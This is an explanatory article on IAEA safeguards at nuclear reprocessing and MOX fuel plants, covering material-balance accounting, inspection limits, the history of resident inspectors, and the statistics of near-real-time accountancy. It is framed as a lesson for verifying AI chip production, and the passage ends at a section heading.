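# Continuous IAEA Safeguards at Nuclear Fuel Plants and What They Offer for Counting Chip Output

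## What inspectors must verify at a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, sends inspectors to civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts their uranium or plutonium to weapons. It calls this work safeguards. At most reactors, inspectors can count the fuel because it comes in assemblies with serial numbers. They can check each assembly against a list when it arrives, during its few years in the core and after it moves to a storage pool. They can't do this at plants that dissolve spent fuel to recover its plutonium, or that make new fuel from plutonium powder. There the material runs through pipes as a solution or sits as powder in glove boxes (sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves), so inspectors can only know how much there is by measuring it.

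For decades, the IAEA has inspected plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. It has applied much of what it has learned about monitoring them continuously at one site, Rokkasho in northern Japan. The site has a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, and beside it a fuel fabrication plant known as J-MOX. Inspecting plants that make advanced AI chips has since raised a similar problem of how to check the output of a factory that seldom stops and guards its trade secrets.

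### From spent fuel to new fuel

Plutonium exists in nature only in traces. It forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and makes up about 1 per cent of the heavy metal in spent fuel. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), which owns both plants at Rokkasho, describes the next steps in a brochure. Spent assemblies arrive in casks and cool in a pool. A machine shears them into short pieces, and acid dissolves the fuel out of its metal tubes. The plant then chemically removes the fission products, which become high-level waste, separates the uranium from the plutonium, and purifies each. It mixes some of the uranium back into the plutonium solution before turning it into powder, so it produces mixed oxide (MOX) powder rather than pure plutonium powder.

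Workers at the fabrication plant then blend the MOX powder with more uranium oxide until plutonium makes up between 4 and 10 per cent of the mixture, depending on the fuel design. They press the mixture into pellets, fire the pellets in a furnace, slide them into metal tubes to make rods, and bundle the rods into assemblies for a reactor.

Inspectors care most about where along this route the material stops being identifiable items and where it becomes items again. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats material as being in item form while it consists of individually identifiable units, such as assemblies, rods or drums. Bulk material is loose, in the form of liquid, gas or powder. Pellets also count as bulk, even though they are solid and in principle countable, because there are a great many of them and nobody identifies them individually in the accounts.

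A spent fuel assembly is an item until the shears cut it. The material is then in bulk form through dissolution, separation and conversion to powder. It becomes an item again when the plant seals the finished powder in a numbered canister, and it remains one in the store. It returns to bulk form when the fabrication plant opens the canister. Once the pellets are inside a closed rod, the plutonium is countable again and stays so unless it is reprocessed.

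Nuclear material stored as separate items, such as canisters, still has to be measured. By counting canisters, an inspector can confirm that the right number is on the shelf, but not what is in them, unless someone measured the contents earlier and can show that nobody has opened the canisters since.

### How much, and how soon

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, obliges every member state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Each state signs its own agreement with the IAEA, and nearly all of these agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153. Japan's agreement has been in force since December 1977. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* quotes the objective in these agreements as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. The IAEA had to define "timely" and "significant"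 numerically so that inspectors could plan their visits.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in conversion and machining, so the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass. For plutonium the figure is 8 kg, whatever the mixture of isotopes, unless at least 80 per cent of it is plutonium-238. For low-enriched uranium, the ordinary reactor fuel, it is 75 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

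The time limits are based on an estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that the secret workshops already exist, that the staff have rehearsed with dummy materials and that the rest of the bomb is finished. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the resulting rule that the time allowed for detection should correspond roughly to this conversion time. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the resulting goals. The table lists them beside the quantities and conversion times from the IAEA's glossary.

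| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium as oxide, nitrate or unirradiated MOX | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The one-month goal only loosely matches the estimate of one to three weeks. An inspector who comes monthly could in the worst case arrive after the metal parts exist, though the estimate leaves out the time for moving the material and assembling the device. Lyman also notes that the IAEA may allow itself longer in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Japan is such a state. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) dates the IAEA's first such finding to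 June 2004 and the start of "integrated safeguards", the lighter regime that the finding permits, to September of that year. For Japan, the one-month goal is therefore better read as a reference point than as a fixed deadline.

Plutonium plants get most of the attention because of the quantities involved. In fuel containing 4 per cent uranium-235, 75 kg of the isotope is spread through nearly two tonnes of uranium, and whoever takes it still has to enrich it. About 100 kg of finished MOX fuel contains 8 kg of plutonium. Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If 1 per cent of that is plutonium, the plant would handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full output, which is a thousand significant quantities, or two or three a day. One significant quantity is about a thousandth of the yearly flow, which is smaller than the error in measuring that flow.

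The IAEA also has to detect both fast and slow theft. Someone might take the whole 8 kg at once, which is the case the timeliness goal is meant for. Or they might take about 22 grams a day for a year, and no single day's records would look wrong. To find a slow loss, an inspector has to add up the plant's records over the whole period and check whether they balance.

### The balance equation

The material accounts cover a defined space, which the IAEA calls a material balance area. This area can be all or part of a plant. It must be possible to determine the amount of material in every transfer across its boundary and, when necessary, the amount inside. The places where these amounts are measured are called key measurement points. A state may ask for a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, so that the step has its own account.

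For each area and each period, the operator works out:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". The first three terms on the right give the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there, and the closing inventory is the amount people measure. "Receipts" and "shipments" cover all increases and decreases. Shipments include, for example, plutonium that leaves in measured waste and plutonium-241 that has decayed into another element in storage.

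Suppose that the powder and pellet section of a fabrication plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium. (The numbers are invented.) It receives 1,000 kg in canisters during the year. It sends out 950 kg in finished rods and 4 kg in waste. The books say that 246 kg should remain. The operator stops the line, cleans out the equipment, measures everything and finds 243.5 kg:

MUF = 200 + 1,000 − 954 − 243.5 = 2.5 kg

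In an area that holds only items, the MUF should be exactly zero, and a figure of 2.5 kg would point to a mistake or a diversion of material. In a bulk area the IAEA expects a figure other than zero. It can be negative, in which case the plant has apparently gained plutonium. An error of 0.25 per cent in measuring the receipts would produce the whole 2.5 kg. So could hold-up, the material that stays in the equipment after shutdown, such as powder on the walls of the glove boxes and in the filters. Operators have to declare hold-up, but they mostly estimate it from models of the equipment, and they recover some of it only when they dismantle the plant. Somebody may also have taken the 2.5 kg. The MUF alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and inspectors next compare it with the combined uncertainty of all the measurements behind it.

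An operator could also hide a diversion by falsifying the records. If the operator removes the 2.5 kg and records 6.5 kg of plutonium in the waste instead of 4, the MUF is zero, and the false number is in an entry that looks routine. The glossary calls this "diversion into D", where D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors' own. Leaving the loss in the balance, in the hope that it passes for measurement error, is "diversion into MUF". Because false entries can bring the MUF to zero, a bulk plant that reported exactly zero year after year would not be reassuring. Inspectors have to measure some of the same material themselves as well as check the operator's sums.

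A reprocessing plant also receives spent fuel assemblies whose plutonium content has only been estimated, based on how the reactor burned the fuel. The plant first measures the plutonium accurately once the fuel has been dissolved, in a tank built for that measurement. The difference between the estimate and the measurement is called the shipper/receiver difference, and the plant records it separately.

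### Checking the entries

Inspectors have two ways of measuring nuclear material. In destructive analysis, they take a small sample of the solution or powder, and a laboratory uses it up in determining its composition by chemistry or mass spectrometry. Combining the result with the weight or volume of the batch gives the most accurate figure available. In non-destructive assay, the material stays in its closed canister while an instrument outside measures the neutrons, gamma rays or heat that the plutonium gives off, and the quantity is calculated from these readings. This method is quicker but generally less exact.

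Containment and surveillance exist largely so that inspectors don't have to measure the same canister every month. Containment means the physical barriers around the material, from the walls of a store to the lid of a can, with seals that show whether anyone has opened them. Surveillance means observation by inspectors or by cameras and other recording devices. If the record from both has no gaps, the inspectors have continuity of knowledge and can keep relying on a measurement made months ago. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they lose that continuity. A broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing, so the inspectors measure again to find out.

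Inspectors combine these checks once a year in the physical inventory verification. The operator takes stock and gives them an itemised list, which they check against the material in the plant. They must watch for dummy items substituted for real material and for plutonium borrowed from another plant for the inspection. They also carry out interim inventory verifications during the year, usually monthly where there is separated plutonium, because a yearly check could not meet a one-month detection goal. Interim checks must fit around plant operations, with material still in the pipes.

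Verification fails if the plant has a pipe that the inspectors don't know about. The state must therefore give the IAEA design information, beginning as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors go through the plant to confirm that it matches the drawings, which they also use to choose the key measurement points.

### Who does what in Japan

The accounts begin with the operator. Japanese law requires JNFL, like every other licensee, to measure and record its nuclear material, report its inventories and every change in them to the government, and accept inspections.

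The Japan Safeguards Office, part of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, is responsible for safeguards for the government. It collects the operators' reports and sends them to the IAEA through the foreign ministry, which handles all official communication. It also arranges inspections with the IAEA and the plants. The office belonged to the education and science ministry until April 2013, when the Authority, which Japan set up after the Fukushima accident, took over safeguards.

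Much of the daily work falls to the Nuclear Material Control Center, a foundation outside the government but mostly funded by it. The Center was founded in 1972 and, according to the Authority, had about 160 staff and a budget of 3.1 billion yen (about 26 million dollars) in fiscal 2018. Its data section processes the operators' reports and evaluates the MUF figures. Since January 2000, the Center has also carried out inspections on the state's behalf. It says the state's inspectors do essentially the same work as their IAEA colleagues on the same visit: they audit the books, count items, attach seals, run the non-destructive instruments and take samples.

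However good the Japanese results are, the IAEA must verify the records independently, judge how well the state's own system works, and test for itself whether measurement error could explain the material unaccounted for (MUF). It then sends the Japanese government one statement on what its inspectors found and another on what it concludes from those findings.

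## 1967 to 1987: inspectors take up residence at reprocessing plants

### West Valley

The first reprocessing plant the IAEA inspected was at West Valley, about forty-five miles south of Buffalo, New York. Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company, had begun reprocessing there in April 1966 (Suda, 1967, *Nuclear Materials Management at Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc.*). The United States had volunteered the fuel from a few reactors so that the IAEA could learn how to inspect, and the inspectors followed that fuel to West Valley.

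For this first inspection, a ten-man IAEA team was resident at the plant in August and September 1967, while the plant processed fuel from the Yankee power reactor, as Downing (1968) reported in *International Inspections in the U. S.* Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, mistakenly date the inspection to 1969. They describe two campaigns with fuel from two reactors, so 1969 may be the year of the second.

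A campaign was a short run on one batch of fuel. The plant calculated the amount of plutonium in a tank from the volume of the solution and its plutonium concentration. To measure the volume, staff blew air down a tube that ended near the bottom of the tank. The pressure needed to push bubbles out showed how deep the liquid was, and staff read that pressure on a manometer, which used a column of water. A laboratory measured the concentration by analysing a sample.

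The inspectors lived near the plant for the length of each campaign and came in for the important measurements. They mostly watched and recorded their own readings from the operator's instruments. Ehinger and Johnson rightly put "independent" in quotation marks when they describe these readings, because an inspector who reads the operator's gauge can catch a false entry in the log but will copy any error in the gauge itself.

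The IAEA had borrowed this practice from the plant's customers. Nuclear Fuel Services made guarantees about recovery and losses, and after each campaign it sent the customer a report on which payment was based. The electricity companies usually hired agents to check the report, who watched the measurements, recorded the data themselves and sometimes had samples analysed separately. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned much of the fuel, also kept an inspector at the site, who monitored compliance with its contract as much as with its safeguards rules.

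The method suited customers better than the IAEA. A customer and a plant have opposing interests, so each has a reason to catch the other's mistakes. The IAEA must consider that the state and the operator might be working together, in which case nobody at the plant has a reason to point out a bad gauge. The contract monitors later began sending diluted samples to their own laboratories, and the IAEA eventually did the same.

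Sharpe, who worked for the IAEA, explains in *I.A.E.A. Safeguards Inspection at Nuclear Fuel Services, West Valley, N. Y.* (1968) that the safeguards agreement covered the plutonium in the Yankee fuel, but the uranium only as far as the inspectors needed it to safeguard the plutonium. He called the restriction unnatural because both metals go through the plant in the same solution.

### Karlsruhe

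Between campaigns, the plant could empty its equipment and wash it out, which made it easier for inspectors to take inventory. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, point out that larger plants running continuously would not have these breaks. According to the IAEA, its routine safeguards at continuously operating reprocessing plants began only in May 1977.

The first plant to need inspectors around the clock was a small one at Karlsruhe in West Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990. It processed about 30 tonnes of spent fuel a year and produced some 300 kg of plutonium, or about 37 significant quantities. Inspectors were on duty or on call day and night, seven days a week.

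The inspectors learned much of what they knew about the process from strip charts, on which a pen draws a line along a moving roll of paper. They followed the charts of 25 selected tanks and copied down the events by hand. On a chart of liquid level, the line falls when the plant pumps solution out of the tank, and the line for the receiving tank should rise at the same time by a matching volume. A fall with no matching rise needs an explanation. Ehinger and Johnson say that inspectors could see at a glance what each part of the plant was doing, and that this made Karlsruhe easier to follow than later plants, where they had to search databases.

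The charts belonged to the operator, and the IAEA had no technical means of proving them genuine. But to hide a transfer, the operator's staff would have had to falsify several charts by hand and make them agree. The inspectors used their notes several times to resolve a discrepancy or confirm the operator's declarations. This was useful evidence about where liquid had gone, but much weaker evidence about plutonium, because tanks of dilute and concentrated solution can stand at the same level.

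The IAEA also learned at Karlsruhe that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them. Small particles of undissolved fuel stayed on the filter, so nobody measured the plutonium in them, and tank gauges would not have revealed the error. The IAEA thought that such particles contributed to the shipper/receiver difference. They also passed through the process into the high-level waste, where they added to the material unaccounted for (MUF). The amounts were very small, though people still dispute how small.

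### Tokai and TASTEX

Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai on the coast north-east of Tokyo, began operating in 1978 and handled around 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Whenever the plant ran, the IAEA kept one inspector there on each of three shifts and sent more for the monthly interim inventory verification.

In a 1980 article in its *Bulletin*, the IAEA explained why it thought continuous inspection was necessary. A reprocessing plant runs day and night for long periods, and most of its equipment is hidden behind concrete. The amount of plutonium entering the process can be determined only by sampling the input tank, so an inspector has to be there for each transfer. The IAEA estimated that this would take at least 900 person-days a year, or three a day. Ideally, the operator would call the inspectors one or two hours before a measurement, reaching them at their office in the plant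 by day and at their homes nearby at night. The inspectors could also visit agreed points at any time.

The first attempt to give these inspectors better tools was TASTEX, the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technique Exercise, which Japan, the United States, France and the IAEA ran from 1978 to 1981. It followed a 1977 joint statement on reprocessing by the Japanese and American governments. Tomikawa (2016) lists the 13 TASTEX tasks in *Experiences of Safeguards Technology Development in JAEA*, and the table groups them by what they were meant to check.

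| What the inspectors wanted to know | What TASTEX tried |
|---|---|
| Which spent fuel arrived, and how long it had burned in the reactor | Cameras above and under water with a crane monitor; gamma-ray scanning of the fuel |
| How much nuclear material stuck to the cut metal tubes | A monitor for the emptied tubes |
| How much solution was in the main tanks | Load cells to weigh it; electronic manometers; an added isotope to calibrate the input tank |
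| How much plutonium the solution contained, and of which isotopes | K-edge densitometer; high-resolution gamma spectrometer; resin-bead samples; plutonium-to-uranium ratio; correlations between isotopes |
| Whether finished plutonium solution had moved | Continuous monitoring of flow, tank levels and valves |
| Whether the books balanced between yearly inventories | A near-real-time accountancy system |

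Some of these tools directly addressed the weakness at West Valley. A resin bead soaks up a tiny amount of plutonium and uranium from a solution, so inspectors could send their own samples to a distant IAEA laboratory without shipping flasks of highly radioactive liquid. The K-edge densitometer measures plutonium concentration on site by passing X-rays through a sample of the solution. Plutonium absorbs X-rays much more strongly just above a certain energy than just below it, and the size of this jump in absorption gives the concentration.

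The programme recommended the electronic manometers, the resin beads, solution monitoring, near-real-time accountancy (closing material balances every few days or weeks without emptying the plant), and containment and surveillance. It recommended further exploration of the K-edge densitometer and other non-destructive methods.

Adoption was slow. A combined K-edge and gamma-ray system reached Tokai in July 1985, and tests on the plant's plutonium solutions continued until 1988 (Sprinkle, Shigeoka and Wachi, *Field Test of New TASTEX System for Plutonium Product Verification*). *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system* (Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues, 1981) reported that the first studies had found near-real-time accountancy would meet the IAEA's goals for quantity and timeliness, but Tokai did not start using it until 1991.

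In 1987 the IAEA introduced an improvement plan for Tokai that listed 28 near-term and long-term needs, some of them carried over from TASTEX. The work continued for about ten years, and in 1995 the IAEA grouped the remaining work into 11 tasks.

According to Ehinger and Johnson, the plan responded to several problems. The IAEA didn't understand the plant's operations well enough. Those who built and ran the plant had not treated safeguards as a priority, and the IAEA had had little or no say in the early design. When it first tried to retrofit safeguards equipment, the results were unusable or inadequate.

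The rules of the time made this likely, because a state did not have to send the IAEA a plant's design information until six months before startup, when the plant was already built. At Tokai, the original gauges could not feed a computer and had to be replaced to collect data automatically. Laying secure data lines through a finished plant was nearly impossible. The IAEA also wanted a system that would take samples without an inspector present and show that nobody had tampered with them, but gave up because installing one would have been too intrusive and expensive. Information about the chemical supplies and utilities was often hard to get because the operator considered it proprietary.

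### The ceiling in paragraph 80

More inspectors would not have solved all of these problems, and the IAEA could not have sent an unlimited number anyway. IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, limits how much routine inspection each kind of plant must accept. Paragraph 80 allows 50 person-days a year for a reactor or a sealed store. For other plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the limit is:

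maximum person-days per year = 30 × √E

Here E is the larger of the plant's inventory and its annual throughput, in effective kilograms. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. Low-enriched uranium counts for far less. The roughly 800 tonnes that pass through a plant of Rokkasho's size each year would add only about 80 effective kilograms if the uranium were enriched to 1 per cent. Throughput means what leaves the plant in a year at nominal capacity, so running at half speed doesn't lower a plant's limit. The limit for this group of plants can't fall below 450 person-days. The formula applies above five effective kilograms, and plants at or below that amount get at most one routine inspection a year.

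For a plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg of plutonium, √E is 89.4, so the ceiling is 30 × 89.4, or about 2,680 person-days. Spread over three shifts a day, 365 days a year, that would keep two or three inspectors in the plant at any hour. The table compares this with the two older plants, counting only plutonium and assuming it made up 1 per cent of the fuel at Tokai.

| Plant | Plutonium per year | Ceiling, person-days per year | Person-days per significant quantity |
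|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 300 kg | 520 | 14 |
| Tokai, at 100 tonnes of fuel | 1,000 kg | 950 | 7.6 |
| A plant of Rokkasho's size | 8,000 kg | 2,680 | 2.7 |

One inspector on each of three shifts for 300 days uses 900 person-days, which is nearly the whole limit calculated for Tokai and leaves little for the monthly inventories. Tokai's actual limit may have been higher, since the formula uses capacity rather than actual output. At Karlsruhe, the same staffing would have far exceeded the limit. Keeping some inspectors on call therefore made sense, because time counts only when an inspector has access to the plant. But even a short visit counts as a whole person-day, since the definition covers any access of up to eight hours.

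The square root matters most at large plants. A plant of Rokkasho's size handles eight times as much plutonium as Tokai, but the IAEA is allowed not quite three times as much routine inspection there. Under paragraph 78, the IAEA must also keep routine inspections to the minimum that still makes safeguards effective, so it can't assume that it may use the full allowance. The state and the IAEA can agree to raise the ceiling if the IAEA's Board finds this reasonable. Special inspections, for cases where the IAEA considers its information inadequate, are additional to the routine allowance.

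### What the residents could and could not find out

Resident inspectors learn what a normal day looks like. This was easier at Karlsruhe because the plant was small, and inspectors there could soon tell routine activities from those that needed a closer look. They could also question the operator while the solution was still in the tank and could be measured again. An inspector who reviews a recording a month later may see that something odd happened, but by then the solution has left the tank.

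Inspectors most need to be present when the plant takes a sample. The laboratory tests only the few millilitres it receives, so a badly mixed tank can produce a false figure as easily as a dishonest analyst can. The IAEA therefore wanted inspectors there while the operator mixed the solution and drew the sample. It also wanted them present when workers removed the emptied fuel tubes or cleaned out equipment for an inventory, because an operator could overstate the plutonium left behind at either point. Instruments could later take over parts of this work, but few were available in the 1970s.

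Ehinger and Johnson support the case for residents with examples, but do not say how often a resident's presence settled a question that records alone would have left open. There is better evidence about the limits of residence. By 1987 the IAEA had spent most of a decade keeping inspectors at Tokai around the clock whenever the plant ran, and it still concluded that it did not understand the plant well enough. It also rotated its multinational staff, so inspectors took some of what they had learned with them when they left. The model agreement limits routine access to agreed strategic points and the records. Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, so they have to ask for anything they want done.

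Having inspectors in the plant also doesn't make measurements more accurate, so if the uncertainty in a year's plutonium flow is larger than 8 kg, it stays larger than 8 kg. Inspectors also can't see a pipe inside a sealed concrete cell. The IAEA wrote in 1980 that nobody could rule out a bypass line in any reprocessing plant, whether or not inspectors had visited during construction. It concluded that the essential check had to be a continuous material balance across the process.

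## Near-real-time accountancy and the limits of measurement

A material balance can reveal a loss only if the loss is large enough to distinguish from the errors in the balance. An error of 1 per cent of the yearly plutonium flow is about 3 kg at a plant like Karlsruhe and 10 kg at Tokai. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, it is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

### Why a yearly balance fails

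The standard deviation, σ, of the material unaccounted for (MUF) describes how widely measurement errors scatter it. At a plant with no losses, about two-thirds of the balances fall within one σ of zero. The IAEA expected a σ of 1 per cent for closing the balance at a reprocessing plant, and Lyman notes that the figure was the same in 2001 as in 1990.

Inspectors have to choose a MUF above which they will investigate. If they set it low, they will keep raising alarms about measurement errors. By convention they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of the balances where nothing is missing, and want to catch a real loss 95 per cent of the time. For errors that follow the normal bell curve, each of these conditions costs 1.645 σ:

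alarm threshold = 1.645 × 80 kg = 132 kg

loss detected 95 per cent of the time = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 263 kg

The second figure is about 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar estimate for Rokkasho in 1990. Lyman reports Miller's result as 246 kg, which implies a yearly flow of about 7.5 tonnes.

Smaller losses can still set off the alarm, but less often. A loss of 132 kg would do so half the time. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1995), in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, puts the chance of detecting a loss of one σ at about 26 per cent. For a loss of 8 kg, or one significant quantity, the same calculation gives 6 per cent. The alarm would go off 5 per cent of the time even if nothing were missing, so a yearly balance is almost useless for detecting the loss of a single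 significant quantity.

Better measurements reduce the smallest detectable loss, but not to 8 kg. James Lovett, a former IAEA official who had coordinated its research on reprocessing safeguards, reviewed the estimates in Physics and Society (1990). Some specialists thought an error of 0.2 per cent was attainable, and others 0.4 per cent. He took 0.3 per cent as a reasonable guess, which lowers the detectable loss to about 75 kg. Detecting 8 kg would require a σ of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the flow. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, even the best chemical methods at the IAEA's laboratory determine a concentration only to between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, and measuring the volume of solution in the tank adds further error.

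Lovett compared the inspector to a bank examiner, who checks that nobody has falsified the bank's statement. Inspectors designed most of their checks to find false entries of 8 kg or more. Lovett saw little reason to look for false entries as small as 8 kg if accounts that nobody had falsified could be wrong by far more.

### Closing the balance more often

If the plant closes its balance every month, only 667 kg of plutonium passes through between inventories. One per cent of that is 6.7 kg, and the detectable loss falls to 22 kg, just under three significant quantities.

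This figure leaves out the errors in the inventory. A plant can empty most of its equipment once a year, so little remains to be measured, but it can't do this every month and still produce much. The plutonium in the running process is then part of both the opening and the closing inventory. Suppose that there is always 200 kg of it and that each inventory has an independent error of 1 per cent, or 2 kg. (The 200 kg is invented.) Independent errors combine as squares, so for the monthly balance:

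σ = √(6.7² + 2² + 2²) = 7.2 kg

The next table applies the same inventory error to balances of different lengths.

| Balance closed every | Plutonium passing through | Detectable loss, flow errors only | Detectable loss, with inventory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,000 kg | 263 kg | 263 kg |
| Month | 667 kg | 22 kg | 24 kg |
| Week | 154 kg | 5 kg | 11 kg |

Shortening the period reduces the flow error but not the inventory error, so each further shortening lowers the detectable loss by less than the one before. Even with no flow error, the detectable loss in this example would be about 9 kg.

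More balances also mean more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent. Keeping the yearly chance to 5 per cent requires a higher threshold, which raises the detectable loss in a month from 22 to about 28 kg, again ignoring inventory errors.

Miller calculated that a large plant could detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity if it took a physical inventory every week. Lyman replied that a physical inventory takes about a week, including preparation, cleanout, measurement and resolving anomalies, so the plant would spend all its time taking stock. Near-real-time accountancy closes the material balance that often while the plant keeps running.

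### How the running plant takes stock

The operator and the inspectors first agree on a cut-off time, the moment that every figure in the inventory must describe. They choose a time when most of the plutonium is in tanks that the plant has calibrated and the inspectors can check. According to Ehinger and Johnson, Tokai needed operating rules for this because collecting all the data for a single moment in a flowing process was a critical difficulty.

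The operator then declares what each tank holds. Lovett explained that this covers most of the material because, at any moment, most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in buffer tanks, which hold solution between process steps. The concentration of the solution feeding a step also gives a fair idea of how much plutonium is in that step.

The rest is unmeasurable inventory, the solution in pipes, pumps, separators, evaporators and the tall columns where the plant separates plutonium from uranium. The operator estimates it from the flow rates and the design of the equipment, or from measurements on neighbouring tanks. JNFL built scale models of Rokkasho's columns and plutonium evaporator to work out formulas for their contents. These estimates don't have to be exact. If a formula always gives 3 kg too much, the same 3 kg is in the opening and closing inventories and cancels out of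 the MUF. The error doesn't fully cancel if the plant changes its flow rate between two cut-off times and the formula doesn't account for the change.

Inspectors must verify these figures before the solution moves on. A Los Alamos paper, *IAEA verification of materials accounting in commercial reprocessing plants*, predicted that larger plants and near-real-time accountancy together might require inspectors to be present continuously and to measure more on site. Sampling limits this work because Rokkasho's system can draw from only a few vessels at once. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that in the early 1990s, preparing a sample, shipping it to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna and analysing it could take up to three months. With that delay, an operator could close a balance every week, but inspectors would be testing figures that nobody had yet checked independently.

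### Testing the series

After some months there is a series of MUF values, one for each period. The values aren't independent, because the closing inventory of one week is the opening inventory of the next. If the operator overestimates Friday's inventory by 2 kg, this week's MUF is 2 kg too low and next week's is 2 kg too high.

Analysts describe such links by covariances, which are positive when two values tend to be wrong in the same direction and negative when they tend to be wrong in opposite directions. Write σ_I for the error of one inventory, σ_F for the part of the flow error that changes at random from week to week, and σ_S for the part that stays the same. With an equal flow each week:

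variance of one week's MUF = 2σ_I² + σ_F² + σ_S²

covariance of neighbouring weeks = σ_S² − σ_I²

covariance of weeks further apart = σ_S²

The analyst predicts the new value of material unaccounted for (MUF) from all the earlier ones and subtracts this prediction from the actual value to get the residual. Dividing each residual by its own standard deviation gives a series of independent values that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, provided that no material is missing and the operator has stated the measurement errors correctly. The second condition was a major problem at Tokai, where Ehinger and Johnson report that the operator lacked reliable figures for its own measurement uncertainties.

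There are several tests for such a series. Lovett wrote that specialists favoured Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page had published in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps a running sum. Each week the analyst adds the new residual, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the sum to zero if it becomes negative:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + residual − allowance)

Random errors raise the sum one week and lower it the next, and the allowance keeps pulling it back towards zero. A run of positive residuals makes the sum climb until it crosses the alarm limit.

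The following invented example gives the residuals in kilograms again, with a σ of 2 kg. The allowance is 1 kg and the alarm limit is 6 kg, which would give about one false alarm every two years with weekly balances. The measurement errors are the same in all three cases, but the losses differ. Nothing disappears in the first case, 8 kg disappears in week 6 in the second, and 0.8 kg disappears every week in the third. For simplicity, each loss affects only that week's residual.

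| Week | No loss: residual | Sum | Sudden loss: residual | Sum | Slow loss: residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −2.4 | 0 | −2.4 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 (alarm) | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | −2.8 | 0 | −2.8 | 4.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
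| 8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The sudden loss sets off the alarm in the week it happens. The slow loss removes the same 8 kg, but the sum never rises above 2. A smaller allowance would make the test more sensitive to slow losses, but the limit would then have to be higher to avoid extra false alarms, which would make the test less sensitive to sudden losses. Even the slow loss in the table is fairly quick, since someone who spread the 8 kg over a year would take only about 0.15 kg a week, less than a tenth of σ.

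### Errors that don't average out

Over a long period, the loss that inspectors can detect depends mostly on how much of the measurement error is random. Suppose that the flow error is 0.3 per cent, or 0.46 kg a week. If it is random, some weeks are too high and others too low, and after 52 weeks the total error is only about 0.46 × √52 = 3.3 kg. If it is systematic, for example because of a wrongly calibrated tank, it has the same sign every week and the total is 0.46 × 52 = 24 kg. Leaving inventory errors aside, the loss that inspectors could reliably detect over the year is 11 kg in the first case and 79 kg in the second. The second figure is the same as for a single yearly balance, so closing the balance more often does not help when the error is systematic.

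Statistics can't distinguish a constant measurement bias from a constant loss, because both produce the same MUF series. Page's test, as Lovett described it, tests for a change in the slope of the cumulative MUF, so it is good at detecting a bias or loss that starts during operation. It doesn't explain a slope that has been there since the plant opened. To explain that, somebody has to check for bias by recalibrating the tank or measuring the same solution in another way.

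Lovett was more hopeful about slow losses than this arithmetic suggests. He cited an estimate by two other specialists, Gupta and Bicking, that near-real-time accountancy with 1 per cent errors could give credible assurance against a loss of 18 kg in one week or 24 kg in a year. He thought the 8 kg goal should be achievable if measurement errors fell to 0.3 per cent, though he conceded that scaling the estimate down in proportion was not strictly correct. The yearly figure is believable only if most of the 1 per cent error is random or the bias is already known. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, IAEA officials admitted that biases in measuring solutions persisted at more than 1 per cent, about ten times the target. On that evidence, Lovett's case is much stronger for sudden losses than for slow ones.

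### At Tokai

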